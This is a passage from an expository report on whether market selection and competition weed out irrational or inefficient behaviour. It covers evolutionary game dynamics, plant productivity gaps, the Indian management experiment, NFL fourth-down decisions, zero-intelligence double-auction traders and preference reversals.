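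The simplest version of the argument starts with rock-paper-scissors in which a win scores 1, a tie 0 and a loss −2. In the only equilibrium, each strategy has a third of the population. Because a loss subtracts more than a win adds, the Smith dynamic pushes the population away from that point and into a permanent cycle.

The next step is to add a twin of scissors, a strategy with exactly the same payoffs. Agents pick the two equally often from the list, so equal numbers switch to each, while each loses agents in proportion to its current share. Suppose 30 percent of the population plays scissors and 10 percent plays the twin. If a fifth of each group leaves and 5 percent of the population joins each, the shares become 29 and 13 percent. As this repeats, the shares become equal. The two together repeatedly exceed a third as the population cycles, so once their shares are equal, the twin repeatedly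 exceeds a sixth.

The last step reduces the twin's payoff by a small amount d in every situation, so that scissors strictly dominates the twin. By continuity, the cycle shifts only slightly if d is small enough, so the twin's share still repeatedly exceeds a sixth.

The twin survives because payoffs never stop changing. When paper is common, scissors and the twin both have high payoffs, so a paper player who happens to consider the twin finds it better than paper. Twin players do switch to scissors, but slowly, because switching gains them only d. Before they have all left, paper becomes common again and more players switch to the twin. If the population came to rest, it would have to be at a Nash equilibrium, where nobody plays a dominated strategy.

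To cover every dynamic that meets the conditions, Hofbauer and Sandholm built a game whose payoffs push the population outward near the center and inward near the edge, trapping it in a ring. They had to use simulations to find out how bad a surviving strategy can be. In the game above, under the Smith dynamic, the twin's share keeps returning to at least 10 percent for penalties up to 0.31, and to at least 1 percent for penalties up to 0.66, a large handicap when a win earns only 1. The twin does less well if agents compare a strategy's payoff with the population's average instead of with their own payoff, because a player who is losing badly no longer settles for a below-average alternative. Its share then keeps returning to at least 10 percent only for penalties up to 0.14.

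Under the replicator dynamic, the ratio between the population shares of two identical strategies stays constant, so even a tiny penalty on one eventually eliminates it. Hofbauer and Sandholm regard this result as fragile. They simulated agents who follow the replicator rule nine times in ten and the Smith rule otherwise, in a game where a loser loses slightly more than a winner gains. A strategy that was a slightly worse copy of another survived.

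Hofbauer and Sandholm accept the objection that people who know a strategy is dominated will stop using it, but they point out that in a large, complicated game people may not know what each strategy would earn in every situation. Agents who always switch to an exact best reply would never choose the dominated twin, but they would need to know the current payoffs precisely.

### Imitators who notice rare strategies

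These results seemed to show that copying eliminates dominated strategies while independent experimentation can preserve them. Mertikopoulos and Viossat (2022), in *Survival of dominated strategies under imitation dynamics*, argue that the contrast comes from the standard models' assumption that each agent meets one other agent at random and considers copying it. An agent's chance of considering a strategy is then proportional to the number of agents using it.

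Suppose instead that a shopkeeper visits three shops and, if they use two different methods, is equally likely to consider either. A method that 10 percent of shops use is then considered 13.6 percent of the time, so rare methods have an advantage. If the shopkeeper considers the method most of the three shops use, the figure falls to 2.8 percent, and common methods have the advantage. Mertikopoulos and Viossat show that either advantage can offset a lower payoff.

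In some models, agents copy successful people without checking whether they would gain by switching. A dominated strategy can then survive even in a two-strategy game. If both strategies had equal payoffs, an advantage for the rarer one would move each toward half the population. Making one slightly worse shifts this equilibrium but doesn't eliminate the strategy. If agents do compare payoffs before switching, a dominated strategy can survive only under changing conditions, such as a cycle or an environment that fluctuates on its own.

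In all these failures, the dominated strategy's payoff disadvantage has to be small relative to whatever keeps bringing people back to it. Cycles or a habit of noticing rare strategies can easily sustain a strategy that does slightly worse, but a large enough disadvantage will usually outweigh them.

### When a mistaken belief pays

Selection can also act on preferences and beliefs, rather than directly on strategies. In these models, each agent chooses whatever it thinks is best, but its actual payoff determines whether agents of its type multiply. An agent with accurate beliefs is certain to win in a decision that affects nobody else, but not in a game, where other players may respond to what they expect it to do.

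The two firms again face a price of 12 minus their total quantity, and each earns 16 when both sell 4. Suppose one owner overestimates the price at every quantity by 3, and the rival knows it. The rival correctly expects the optimist to sell 6 and cuts its own quantity to 3. The price is then 3, so the optimist earns 18 and the rival earns 9. Unlike the spiteful firm in the earlier example, the optimist earns more than it would have with correct beliefs.

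Heifetz, Shannon and Spiegel (2003), in *What to Maximize if You Must*, proved that this result extends beyond such markets. In almost every game, and for almost every way of distorting a player's payoffs, some degree of distortion helps the player by changing what opponents do. Selection that favors higher payoffs therefore won't eliminate the distortion. The example suggests why small distortions are so often useful. An owner who overestimates the price by 0.3 sells slightly too much, which by itself would reduce profit by only about 0.02. But the rival's response adds about 0.40, so the owner ends up with 16.38.

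If optimism pays, it will spread, and the advantage doesn't last. In this market, the process stops when both owners overestimate the price by 2.4, so selection leaves firms that are coherent but wrong about demand. Each sells 4.8 and earns 11.52, compared with 16 if both saw demand correctly. But an owner who alone became accurate would earn only 10.24, because the other would keep overproducing.

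The example assumes that agents maximize what they believe to be their payoff. Acemoglu and Yildiz (2001), in *Evolution of Perceptions and Play*, object that selection does not firmly support this assumption, because agents who misperceive the world may do better if they don't maximize. If the rival in our market could not detect an owner's optimism and kept selling 4, an owner who overestimated the price by 3 would sell 5.5 and earn only 13.75. An owner with the same mistaken belief who sold 4 out of habit would earn 16. Selection acts on what the firms sell, so an owner whose two errors cancel does as well as one who makes no errors.

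The outcome in that example also depends on whether others can see the bias. Eddie Dekel, Jeffrey Ely and Okan Yilankaya (2007), and Efe Ok and Fernando Vega-Redondo in earlier work, found that selection favors agents who pursue their own actual payoff when matching is random and preferences are completely hidden. *What to maximize if you must* (2007), the published version of Heifetz and colleagues' paper, shows that payoff maximizers need not prevail when agents observe preferences imperfectly. Dekel, Ely and Yilankaya also found that even a small chance of seeing an opponent's preferences exactly can destabilize a strict Nash equilibrium, one in which anyone who switches alone does worse.

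Suppose two partners earn 1 each if both use an old technology, 2 each if both use a new one, and nothing if they use different ones. At first everyone uses the old one. Then a few newcomers arrive who are willing to use either. They use the old technology with strangers and the new one whenever they recognize each other. They never earn less than the incumbents and occasionally earn more, so they spread even if they rarely recognize each other.

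This works only if recognition is reliable. Pardo (2017), in *A note on "Evolution of Preferences"*, showed that when the signal about an opponent's preferences is almost uninformative, all strict Nash equilibria remain stable, no matter how often agents receive it. In the example, newcomers are rare at first, so if they can barely tell each other from incumbents, most of the people they "recognize" will be incumbents, and those meetings will earn them nothing.

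A bias therefore helps its holder only if opponents can detect it and have reason to respond. Two airlines that have competed on the same route for years may meet both conditions. An optimistic wheat farmer among thousands meets neither, because no other farmer would plant less in response, and the optimist would grow too much wheat.

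## How long inefficient firms survive competition

Models of selection predict which firms should win, but not how quickly real markets remove the losers. Economists have studied this mainly with factory records of each plant's inputs and output. If selection were fast and strong, plants that make the same product should be about equally productive.

### Productivity gaps within an industry

Plants in the same industry can differ widely in productivity. In *Product Substitutability and Productivity Dispersion* (2004), Syverson used 1977 census records to measure total factor productivity at plants in 443 narrowly defined US manufacturing industries, such as manufactured ice. Total factor productivity is output divided by a weighted combination of labor, capital and materials. In the average industry, the plant at the 90th percentile produced 1.92 times as much as the plant at the 10th percentile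 from the same measured inputs. With the inputs weighted another way, the ratio is about 2.7. Syverson's survey *What Determines Productivity?* (2010) cites average ratios above 5 for China and India.

The productivity gap between US plants in the same industry has widened. According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *How does productivity vary by establishment?* (2024), the plant at the 75th percentile of the average industry was 59 percent more productive than the plant at the 25th percentile in 1987, and 70 percent more productive in 2021. When larger plants get more weight, the gap grows only from 58 to 63 percent, so small plants account for much of the increase.

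These figures somewhat overstate differences in skill, because productivity here means the output that measured inputs don't explain. A plant with unusually good workers will look well run even if it isn't. The size of the gap also depends on how statisticians clean the data. In *Plant-to-Table(s and Figures)*, Rotemberg and White (2021) found much more variation in US plants' original answers than in the edited version that researchers commonly use. Still, Syverson judges that the differences between plants are usually too large for the choice of method to matter much.

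Syverson's survey reports that plants typically keep 60 to 80 percent of their productivity lead or deficit relative to their industry's average from one year to the next. At 70 percent, a plant that starts 20 percent below average would be about 4 percent below after five years. Plants probably catch up more slowly than this, because a plant that underreports its output one year will seem to recover the next. Less productive plants are also more likely to close, in almost every country, period and industry that economists have examined. Competition therefore does remove inefficient plants, but others keep replacing them, because some new plants are inefficient and some existing plants suffer setbacks.

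### Why high-cost plants stay open

A plant can survive high costs if its customers find it hard to switch. Suppose one concrete plant has costs of $90 a cubic yard, another has costs of $110, and trucking adds $2 a mile. If the plants are 20 miles apart, the cheaper concrete costs $130 delivered to the other plant's gate, so the expensive plant keeps its local customers. If they are 8 miles apart, it costs $106, and the efficient plant can win even the customers next door to the expensive one.

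Brands, special features and long relationships with customers can protect a plant in the same way. In Syverson's 2004 model, owners must also pay to enter an industry before they learn how efficient they will be. Those with very high costs give up at once, but many who are much less efficient than the best can still make a profit. As the model predicts, Syverson found smaller productivity gaps in industries where customers could switch suppliers more easily. He also found this pattern within the concrete industry, where the worst plants were more productive and the gaps were smaller in areas with denser construction.

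The owner of a low-productivity plant may still be making good decisions, because improvements cost money and it may be right to run old machines until they wear out. The productivity gaps therefore show that inefficient firms can survive competition, but not that irrational ones can.

Selection also acts on profit, and the more efficient firm is not always the more profitable one. Two ice plants might each spend $1,100 a day. One makes 120 blocks and sells them for $9 each, taking in $1,080. The other makes 100 blocks but has no rival nearby, so it charges $12 and takes in $1,200. The first plant is 20 percent more efficient but loses $20 a day, while the second earns a profit of $100.

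Foster, Haltiwanger and Syverson (2008), in *Reallocation, Firm Turnover, and Efficiency*, separated the effects of efficiency and demand on plant survival in industries where they could observe prices and physical quantities. More efficient plants tended to charge less. Earlier studies measured output by revenue, so they mixed efficiency with demand and understated how much each affects survival. Demand mattered a great deal even for plants whose products were nearly identical.

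### Replacing firms or changing them

Syverson's survey describes two industries in which competition raised productivity in different ways. In US retailing, almost all the productivity growth came from national chains opening stores while less efficient single-store firms closed. In US iron ore mining, the existing mines improved. For decades, the cost of shipping foreign ore had protected them, and they had produced about two tons per worker-hour. Around 1980, Brazilian ore became as cheap as theirs in the Great Lakes region. The mines negotiated looser work rules that let managers move workers between tasks, and by 1985 they produced four tons per worker-hour.

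The mines could presumably have made some of these changes years earlier. The old rules may have suited the miners, so they may have been partly a way of sharing the profits rather than a mistake. Protected firms can also have a good reason to put off improvements. Suppose a new method would save a factory $30,000, but installing it means losing 10,000 units of output. A factory that earns $5 profit on each unit would lose $50,000 and shouldn't switch, while one that earns $1 would lose $10,000 and should. Competition can therefore make an improvement worthwhile by reducing the profit on each unit.

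In *Measuring and Explaining Management Practices Across Firms and Countries*, Bloom and Van Reenen (2007) studied management through telephone interviews at 732 medium-sized firms in the United States, Britain, France and Germany. Interviewers asked managers open questions about 18 practices, such as how the firm promotes people, and scored the answers without telling the managers. Firms with higher scores were more productive, more profitable and more likely to survive. But moving from the 25th to the 75th percentile of scores was associated with only 3.2 to 7.5 percent higher productivity, less than a quarter of the gap between the 25th and 75th percentiles of productivity.

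Weak competition and the custom of passing control to the eldest son together accounted for about half of the long tail of badly managed firms. Competition could shrink that tail either by closing such firms or by leading them to improve. *Management as a Technology?* (Bloom, Sadun and Van Reenen, 2012), which reported preliminary work on more than 8,000 firms, attributed about 30 percent of the US lead in management to stronger selection.

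### The Indian textile experiment

These correlations don't prove that management causes success, because successful firms may just be able to afford better management. In *Does Management Matter?*, Bloom, Eifert and colleagues (2013) tested for a causal effect with an experiment on large Indian textile firms. The experiment covered 17 firms and ran from 2008 to 2011, according to IPA's *Impact of Management Consulting on Firm Productivity in India*. Consultants diagnosed problems at every plant in the study, then spent four months at randomly chosen plants helping managers carry out the recommendations. The control plants received only the diagnosis.

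Innovation Growth Lab, which catalogs business experiments, reports that the extra help cut quality defects by about a third and inventory by about a sixth, while output rose by 9.4 percent. Productivity rose by 17 percent in the first year. PEDL (2017), a research program on firms in poor countries, estimates that profit rose by $325,000 per firm that year and that the consulting cost about $250,000. At that rate, a firm could have recovered the cost in about nine months. Within three years, the new practices had also led firms to open more plants.

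Bloom and colleagues concluded that the firms had not adopted the practices earlier mainly because they lacked information. Many owners had never heard of the practices or did not believe they would help, so these owners were mistaken rather than incoherent. Competition had not driven the badly managed firms out of business, apparently because better firms had too little managerial time to expand and take their customers. The experiment covered only 17 firms in one industry, so it shows that a large missed profit can last but not how common such missed profits are.

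### Supermarkets that charge the same price everywhere

Large companies with plenty of data miss profits too. *Uniform Pricing in U.S. Retail Chains* (DellaVigna and Gentzkow, 2019) found that most American food, drugstore and mass-merchandise chains charge nearly the same prices in all their stores, even though customers and competitors differ widely from store to store. The paper estimates that the median chain earns $16 million a year less than it would with optimal prices. An NBER summary of an earlier version, *The Effects of Uniform Pricing by US Retail Chains* (2018), puts the loss at 7 to 9 percent of profits.

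To see where such a loss comes from, suppose an item costs a chain $2. At price P, its store in a poor town sells 80 − 10P units and its store in a rich town sells 120 − 10P. The most profitable prices are $5 in the poor town, which earns $90, and $7 in the rich town, which earns $250. The best single price for both towns is $6, which earns $80 and $240. Charging that single price loses the chain $20 of a possible $340, or about 6 percent, even though it is only $1 away from the best price in each town.

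DellaVigna and Gentzkow point to managerial inertia and concern for the brand's image as likely reasons. Concern for the brand might make uniform prices sensible if customers resent paying more than people in the next town. A chain may also have too little data to estimate demand reliably at each store, and uniform prices may prevent costly local price wars. The $16 million therefore reflects error only to the extent that a chain could find and charge better prices without incurring such costs.

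If charging similar prices across a chain's stores is mostly an error, it may last because most rival chains make it too. Differences in average prices between chains are roughly what profit maximization would predict. Chains seem to choose a good overall price level but fail to adjust it from store to store.

### Bidding in the Texas electricity market

Economists have to guess at most firms' costs, but they can estimate what an electricity generator spends to produce another unit of power. In the Texas balancing market, which matched supply to demand at short notice, firms submitted schedules of how much they would generate at each price. Researchers could calculate each firm's most profitable schedule and compare it with the one the firm submitted.

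*Understanding Strategic Bidding in Restructured Electricity Markets* reports that large firms bid close to this benchmark, while several small ones submitted schedules that were much too steep, offering too little extra power as the price rose. Suppose a small firm can generate a megawatt-hour for $30 but doesn't offer it at the market price of $45. The firm forgoes a profit of $15, and if a rival generates the megawatt-hour for $40 instead, society spends $10 more than necessary. The large firms' bids also wasted resources, but profitably, because these firms used their market power to withhold cheap electricity and raise the price.

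The small firms moved closer to the benchmark over time, but their small stakes seem to have limited their effort. If bad bidding costs a firm $150,000 a year and a better trader costs $200,000, the firm is right to tolerate the bad bids. A firm ten times larger with the same problem should hire the trader.

In *Does Strategic Ability Affect Efficiency?*, Hortaçsu, Luco and colleagues (2019) explained the differences with a cognitive hierarchy model, in which firms differ in how many steps ahead they reason about their rivals' bids. Larger firms and firms with more educated managers reasoned further ahead. In presenting the work, they contrasted a firm with about 18,000 megawatts of capacity, whose trader had come from energy trading, with a 500-megawatt firm whose trader had spent most of their career operating power systems. They also calculated that some mergers could lower production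 costs by bringing weak bidders under better management, even though mergers reduce competition.

### Fourth down

Professional American football has intense competition, a clear goal and detailed public records. A team has four attempts, called downs, to advance ten yards, and gets four more if it succeeds. On fourth down it can "go for it" by trying to gain the remaining yards, but if it fails, the other team takes over at that spot. The safer choice is to kick the ball, either to try for three points or to send it far downfield (a punt).

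*Do Firms Maximize?* (Romer 2006) uses play-by-play data to estimate the average payoff of each choice at different places on the field. Suppose gaining the first down is worth 2 points on average, failing loses 2, and punting loses 0.5. A team that succeeds half the time averages 0 by going for it, so it should go for it, as should any team that succeeds more than 37.5 percent of the time.

Romer found that football teams kicked far too often on fourth down. According to *Strategies on fourth down from a mathematical point of view*, his estimates favored going for it with up to 5 yards to gain at midfield, and with up to 3 even at a team's own 10-yard line. Early in games, teams almost always kicked.

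A losing team in the National Football League does not go out of business, so competition would have to weed out bad decisions by getting coaches fired. The threat of being fired could even preserve the error of punting too often, if owners blame a coach more for a failed gamble than for a punt. The coach would then be maximizing his chance of keeping his job, and the team's mistake would lie in how it judges coaches.

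Publishing the calculation did not quickly change coaches' behavior. More than four years after Romer's paper went online, the writer Michael Lewis complained in an ESPN column that coaches were resisting its conclusion. In 2013, Brian Burke and Kevin Quealy produced a similar strategy and helped create a *New York Times* tool that recommended a choice during games. *What was lost?* later found no evidence that coaches had changed their decisions in response to Romer's paper.

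Teams did eventually start going for it more often on fourth down. With one yard to gain, they still went for it less than half the time in 2017, but they did so 69 percent of the time early in the 2020 season, according to ProFootballTalk's *Fourth down conversions way up this year* (2020). PFF's *Identifying the NFL’s most and least aggressive teams on fourth down* reports a record average of 30.75 fourth-down attempts per team in 2025, up from 16.72 ten years earlier. The season is now one game longer, so the increase per game is about 73 percent. Punts fell to their lowest rate on record in 2025, though Fox Sports' *NFL's fourth-down revolution and new rules lead to record-low punts in 2025* (2025) partly attributes this to a new kickoff rule and changes to the balls that kickers use.

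Fox Sports reports that on fourth-and-one in the opponent's half, teams went for it 70 percent of the time in 2014 and 88 percent in 2024, while their success rate rose from 64 to 72 percent. These figures help answer the objection to Romer's advice that coaches used to go for it only when they had an unusually good chance. If that were so, more attempts should have lowered the success rate. Offenses may have improved for other reasons, but the extra attempts were evidently not hopeless.

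A free, public and fairly simple correction took more than a decade to spread through a league of 32 teams that study each other every week. Some coaches may have changed their minds, and some teams may have hired new coaches who already accepted the analysis. We can't tell from the totals whether teams now go for it at the right moments. A coach who copies his rivals' boldness without doing the calculation could go for it too often.

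## Orderly markets with random traders

Competition can leave costly mistakes in place for decades, as it has in factories and football teams. A market full of such mistakes may still look much like a textbook market, because budgets and trading rules limit what even a careless person can do. Economists have tested how strong this effect is by replacing rational agents with agents that choose at random.

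### Shoppers who choose at random

Gary Becker, an economist of the Chicago school, published the basic argument in 1962. A shopper who divides $100 between rice and beans at random, with every split equally likely, buys less rice on average when its price rises. The average is 50 pounds when rice is $1 a pound and 25 pounds when it is $2.

Part of this drop occurs because the higher price makes the shopper poorer. To isolate the rest, economists imagine raising the shopper's income just enough to buy the old average basket of 50 pounds of each, which takes $150 if beans still cost $1. The random shopper then spends an average of $75 on rice and gets 37.5 pounds, still less than 50. A maximizer who had chosen 50 pounds of each would not buy more rice either, because any basket with more rice that fits the new budget also fit the old one, and the maximizer had already rejected it.

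Becker's other extreme was the "inert" consumer, who keeps buying the same things for as long as possible. Calnitsky and Dupuy-Spencer (2013), in *The economic consequences of homo economicus*, explain why habit also reduces demand when the price rises. After the compensated price rise, someone used to 30 pounds of rice and 70 of beans needs $130 and can keep buying the same amounts. Someone used to 80 pounds of rice and 20 of beans would need $180 but has only $150, which buys at most 75 pounds of rice. Some inert consumers have to cut back on rice and none has to buy more, so total rice purchases fall.

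The random splits don't have to be equally likely. Peck (2006), in *A Quick Look at Becker's Irrational Consumer*, showed that only the average share of the budget spent on a good matters, provided it stays the same when the price changes. If shoppers spend an average of 30 percent on rice, their average purchases fall from 30 pounds to 15 when the price doubles, however much individual shoppers differ. A maximizer who always preferred to spend 30 percent on rice would buy the same amounts. Cerreia-Vioglio, Maccheroni and colleagues (2021), in *Law of demand and stochastic choice*, extended the result to a broader class of random choice, in which consumers at least dismiss options clearly worse than others.

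*Of Microfoundations (In Memoriam Gary Becker)* (2018) summarizes a similar argument that Becker made about firms. Firms can't lose money forever, so a higher price lets more of them stay in business, and supply rises even if none of them maximizes profit.

Random shoppers produce orderly demand but may benefit little from what they buy. For example, a shopper who is allergic to beans would still spend half the budget on them. Calnitsky and Dupuy-Spencer conclude that economists who drop the assumption of rationality can still explain a market's order but can no longer claim that its outcome is optimal.

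### Smith's double auction

Later in 1962, Israel Kirzner objected that Becker's shoppers respond to prices, but their behavior doesn't explain those prices. If rice is too expensive and sacks of it pile up unsold, somebody has to notice and lower the price. Kirzner thought this required people who revise their plans when the plans fail, which random and inert shoppers never do. The editors' introduction to a later edition of Kirzner's *The Economic Point of View* (1960) reports a further objection, that Becker had implicitly assumed that consumers have objectives, which would make them rational.

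In a 1948 experiment, Edward Chamberlin let buyers and sellers meet at random and bargain in private. Prices fluctuated, and the traders realized only part of the possible gains from trade. Vernon Smith changed the rules in 1962 and got a very different result. In his continuous double auction, any buyer can announce a bid and any seller an asking price at any time, and everyone sees all the offers and trades. A trade takes place when a bid and an ask meet.

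Smith told each buyer privately what a unit was worth and each seller what it would cost. A buyer with a value of $10 who paid $7 earned $3. Because Smith had set the values and costs, he could calculate the equilibrium price, at which buyers want to buy as many units as sellers want to sell. Prices quickly approached this level, although no trader knew enough to calculate it.

Smith's traders wanted to make money, so his experiments could not show whether the result came from their efforts or from the rules of the auction.

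### A trading strategy in one line of code

In *The importance of structural rationality*, Sunder recalls how he and Dan Gode came to separate the two. After the 1987 stock market crash, which many people blamed on computerized trading, he taught a course on program trading at Carnegie Mellon University. In one double auction with six buyers and six sellers, theory predicted a price between $82 and $86. When the students traded by hand, prices soon settled in the low eighties. The students then wrote trading programs. With these, prices started near $100 and reached the predicted range, but remained more volatile than when the students traded by hand.

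The students asked their teachers for a program to compete against, and Gode and Sunder wrote one with a single line of code. A seller asked a random price between its cost and $200, and a buyer bid a random price between zero and its value. The programs had no memory and no strategy for earning more. They only avoided offers that would lose money if accepted.

Twelve copies of this program, which Gode and Sunder called "zero-intelligence" traders, realized about 99 percent of the possible gains from trade, almost the same share as the students. Gode and Sunder spent months looking for a bug that would explain this and found many, but none that changed the result. When they tested a version that could make losing trades, prices were far more erratic and the programs missed some of the possible gains.

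### Why avoiding losses captures most of the gains

The small market from the beginning of this report shows what the no-loss rule does. Two buyers value a good at 10 and 8, three sellers have costs of 3, 5 and 9, and the largest possible gain is 10. Buyers bid at random between zero and their value, and sellers ask at random between their cost and 20. To simplify the auction, suppose that one buyer and one seller meet at random and trade if the bid is at least as high as the ask. Such meetings continue until no remaining pair could trade without a loss. The chance of a trade at each meeting is:

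| | Seller with cost 3 | Seller with cost 5 | Seller with cost 9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buyer with value 10 | 14.4% | 8.3% | 0.5% |
| Buyer with value 8 | 9.2% | 3.8% | 0% |

Both buyers always buy a unit, so the market loses some gains from trade only if the seller with a cost of 9 sells in place of a lower-cost seller. That seller can trade only if a bid and an ask both fall between 9 and 10, which happens in about 3 percent of runs. Average efficiency is therefore about 99 percent.

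Suppose there is no rule and everyone names a random price between 0 and 20. Every pair is then equally likely to trade, the expensive seller sells two times in three, and average efficiency falls to 67 percent. Raising that seller's cost from 9 to 12 lowers efficiency to 47 percent without the rule but raises it to 100 percent with the rule, because the rule keeps both buyers from bidding as much as 12. With the rule, a seller with a cost of 6 would take a cheaper seller's place more often than one with a cost of 9, but the market would lose less each time.

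Sunder uses this trade-off to work out how badly an auction with random bidders can do. Suppose one seller has a unit that costs nothing, one buyer values it at 100, and a large crowd of other buyers value it at 50. The highest bid wins. Somebody in the crowd will bid almost 50, so the buyer who values the unit at 100 loses whenever they bid less than that, which happens half the time. Each loss wastes 50, so the average waste is 25. If the crowd values the unit at 20, the wrong buyer wins only 20 percent of the time and wastes 80, for an average of 16. If the crowd values it at 80, the average is again 16. Average waste is greatest when the crowd values the unit at 50, so average efficiency never falls below 75 percent, whereas a lottery among all the buyers could bring it close to zero.

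If the seller can also name prices, this minimum rises to about 80 percent, because a low-value buyer then has to beat the seller's ask as well as the other bids. Random traders also need many attempts to trade efficiently. With one buyer who values a unit at 100 and one seller whose cost is zero, a random bid exceeds a random ask only half the time, so a single-round auction would be 50 percent efficient. In Gode and Sunder's auction, each trade canceled all the other offers, so the remaining traders kept drawing new prices.

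### Whether the prices converge

Gode and Sunder also claimed that prices in their random markets converged to near the equilibrium, but Gjerstad and Shachat dispute this in *Individual Rationality and Market Efficiency*. In their comparison, the typical standard deviation of prices within a trading period was 8.53 with random programs and 1.70 with people who had already traded for several periods. It was 1.74 with a program that used past offers to estimate which prices others would accept and then chose the most profitable one.

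Prices can appear to converge to equilibrium even when the traders are random programs, because the traders with the most to gain tend to trade first. In our small market, the most likely opening trade is between the buyer with a value of 10 and the seller with a cost of 3, at any price from 3 to 10. The remaining buyer can then trade only with the seller whose cost is 5, at a price between 5 and 8, which is also the equilibrium range. The programs don't learn from these trades, so when everyone has new units to trade the next day, the first price can again be anywhere from 3 to 10.

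In some markets, random traders get the price wrong even on average. Suppose three sellers each have a cost of 20 and two buyers each value the good at 100. The equilibrium price is 20, since at any higher price all three sellers want to sell and only two can. But random sellers don't deliberately undercut each other. If each meeting produces one random bid and one random ask, and either is equally likely to set the price, the average price is 60. This changes how buyers and sellers divide the gains from trade, but the market still realizes all the possible gains, because the sellers have identical costs and it doesn't matter which one misses out.

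Gode and Sunder's experiment only partly answers Kirzner. Calnitsky and Dupuy-Spencer think it answers him because it shows the rules alone moving prices toward equilibrium. But for the price to fall from 60 to 20, the seller who keeps failing to sell has to notice and ask for less, which is the kind of revision Kirzner had in mind.

### How much rationality the no-loss rule contains

Gode and Sunder described the no-loss rule as a budget constraint that the market imposes. Gjerstad and Shachat reply that no real market could impose it. An auction house can check that a bidder has $500, but it can't know that the bidder values the painting at only $300, and it has no reason to refuse a bid of $400. The rule therefore restricts how traders behave, because it requires them to know what the good is worth to them and refuse any trade that would leave them worse off.

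Gjerstad and Shachat add that Leonid Hurwicz, Roy Radner and Stanley Reiter had proved a more general result in 1975. Under weak conditions, people who propose trades at random, but never ones that would make them worse off, eventually reach an allocation in which nobody can gain without someone else losing. *Is individual rationality essential to market price formation?* likewise argues that zero-intelligence traders are more rational than economists had believed, because each trade improves their position even though they don't maximize.

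Sunder maintains that the rule is barely stricter than having to pay one's bills. This is roughly right for dealers who buy to resell, since a dealer who keeps paying more than the resale price runs out of money. But wasteful shoppers stay in the market, as Conlisk observed, and no auction rule will stop them from overpaying.

Gjerstad and Shachat are right that the traders supply part of the market's efficiency, but a small part compared with what economic theory usually assumes. A program that follows the no-loss rule may bid 9 for a unit and then bid 2 for it a moment later. It has no plan and no beliefs about other traders, and it can be very bad at making money.

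### What orderly markets reveal about traders

Friedman wanted economists to judge the assumption of maximization by its predictions. But a correct prediction supports an assumption only if the alternatives would have predicted something else, and random shoppers also buy less when prices rise. *Gary Becker's irrational agents still find an equilibrium* (Murray, 2024) quotes Becker as writing that the main evidence that households behave "as if" they were rational supports equally well the claim that they behave "as if" they were irrational. He still saw his paper as a defense of standard theory, because the theory's conclusions about markets would survive even if its account of individuals was wrong. *Of Microfoundations* objects that if economists can drop an assumption without changing a prediction, the prediction gives them no reason to keep it.

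In *Random behavior and the as-if defense of rational choice theory*, Moscati and Tubaro (2009) examined experiments that compare utility maximization with random choice as explanations of consumer demand. *Becker random behavior and the as-if defense of rational choice theory* reviews six such experiments, finds the as-if defense weak in several ways, and argues that the defense has led to worse experiments.

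Market data can rule out some kinds of random choice. If a shopper splits their budget at random, doubling their income doubles their average spending on every good. Real households spend a smaller share of their income on food as they get richer, a pattern known as Engel's law, so they are not splitting their budgets this way. But this does not show that they maximize utility, since a habit of buying about the same amount of food at any income would produce the same pattern.

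Efficient auctions are even weaker evidence that their traders are rational. Sunder reports that double auctions for assets with uncertain payoffs reach the same equilibrium whether traders update probabilities correctly or use biased rules of thumb. But laboratory markets for assets that people can resell often produce price bubbles. When an auction does work well, its rules may be the main reason.

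Records of individual choices are more informative. If the price of rice doubles and income stays the same, a quarter of Becker's random shoppers will buy more rice than before, even though the average falls by half. A random shopper who faces the same prices the next day will usually choose a quite different basket, while a maximizer with a fixed best basket will buy it again. An inert shopper will also buy the same basket again, so an experimenter has to change prices and income several times to test whether one set of preferences could explain all of a person's choices.

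## Whether market experience makes people more consistent

Traders who bid at random can make an auction efficient without learning anything, but human traders do learn. If trading taught them to be consistent, competition could produce consistent agents without driving anyone out of the market. Experimenters test this by taking a common inconsistency and checking whether it persists after repeated trading.

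### Preference reversals

Lichtenstein and Slovic (1971), in *Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions*, had people choose between a fairly safe bet and a long shot with a bigger prize, and later bid for each separately. People who chose the safe bet often bid more for the long shot, a pattern known as preference reversal. Lichtenstein and Slovic suggested that bidders start from the amount they could win and adjust it downward. If they adjust too little, they will overprice the long shot, because its prize is larger.

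Suppose the safe bet offers a 90 percent chance of $10 and the long shot a 20 percent chance of $45, so each pays $9 on average. A woman chooses the safe bet over the long shot, but values the safe bet at $8 and the long shot at $12. A trader can sell her the long shot for $12, let her swap it for the safe bet, and then buy the safe bet from her for $8. She again holds neither bet and is $4 poorer.

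Chu and Chu (1990), in *The Subsidence of Preference Reversals in Simplified and Marketlike Experimental Settings*, ran money pumps on their subjects and found that preference reversals subsided. A money pump gives unusually clear feedback, since the subject is certain to lose money and can trace the loss to her own answers. Someone who overpays for long shots in an ordinary market wins occasionally and may take years to notice the mistake.

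The victim can also stop the pump without working out which bet she prefers. She could cut her price for the long shot to $7 or start choosing the long shot over the safe bet. Either change makes her consistent, but the two imply opposite preferences.

Ordinary auctions can reduce reversals even when nobody is trying to exploit the bidders. In some experiments where the highest bidder won and paid the second-highest bid, reversals appeared in the first round but had largely faded by the fifth. However, Loomes, Starmer and Sugden (2010), in *Preference reversals and disparities between willingness to pay and willingness to accept*, controlled for factors that earlier experiments had neglected and found that reversals did not fade in repeated markets. They doubt that repeated trading makes even the marginal traders (those whose bids determine the price) consistent.

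Braga, Humphrey and Starmer (2009), in *Market experience eliminates some anomalies--and creates new ones*, found that a moderate amount of trading did eliminate the usual reversals. With more trading, however, subjects began to make the opposite mistake, choosing the long shot but putting a higher price on the safe bet. Without market experience, this is far less common than the usual reversal, according to *Is Preference Reversal Just Stochastic Variation?*

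The new mistake seems to come from a tendency to bid less after a bad result. In our example, the long shot has about a 1 in 3 chance of losing five times in a row, while the safe bet has a 1 in 100,000 chance. Someone who bids less after every loss will therefore keep lowering their price for the long shot, even though they know the odds and a loss gives them no new information. As the price falls, it will pass through a range where it happens to agree with their choices. If an experiment stopped at that point, the market would seem to have made them rational.

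### Discovering a preference or copying a price

Charles Plott proposed in 1996 that people discover their preferences through experience. On this view, inconsistent choices come from inexperience, and trading corrects them by helping people learn what they wanted all along. In *Do anomalies disappear in repeated markets?*, Loomes, Starmer and Sugden (2003) designed an experiment to compare this view with what they called the shaping hypothesis, that preferences themselves adjust to market prices.

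The two views make different predictions if people see different prices. Suppose one group has seen a mug sell for about $4 and another has seen the same mug sell for about $8. If people are discovering what the mug is worth to them, the two groups' bids should become more similar as they gain experience. If they are following the price, their bids should stay near $4 and $8.

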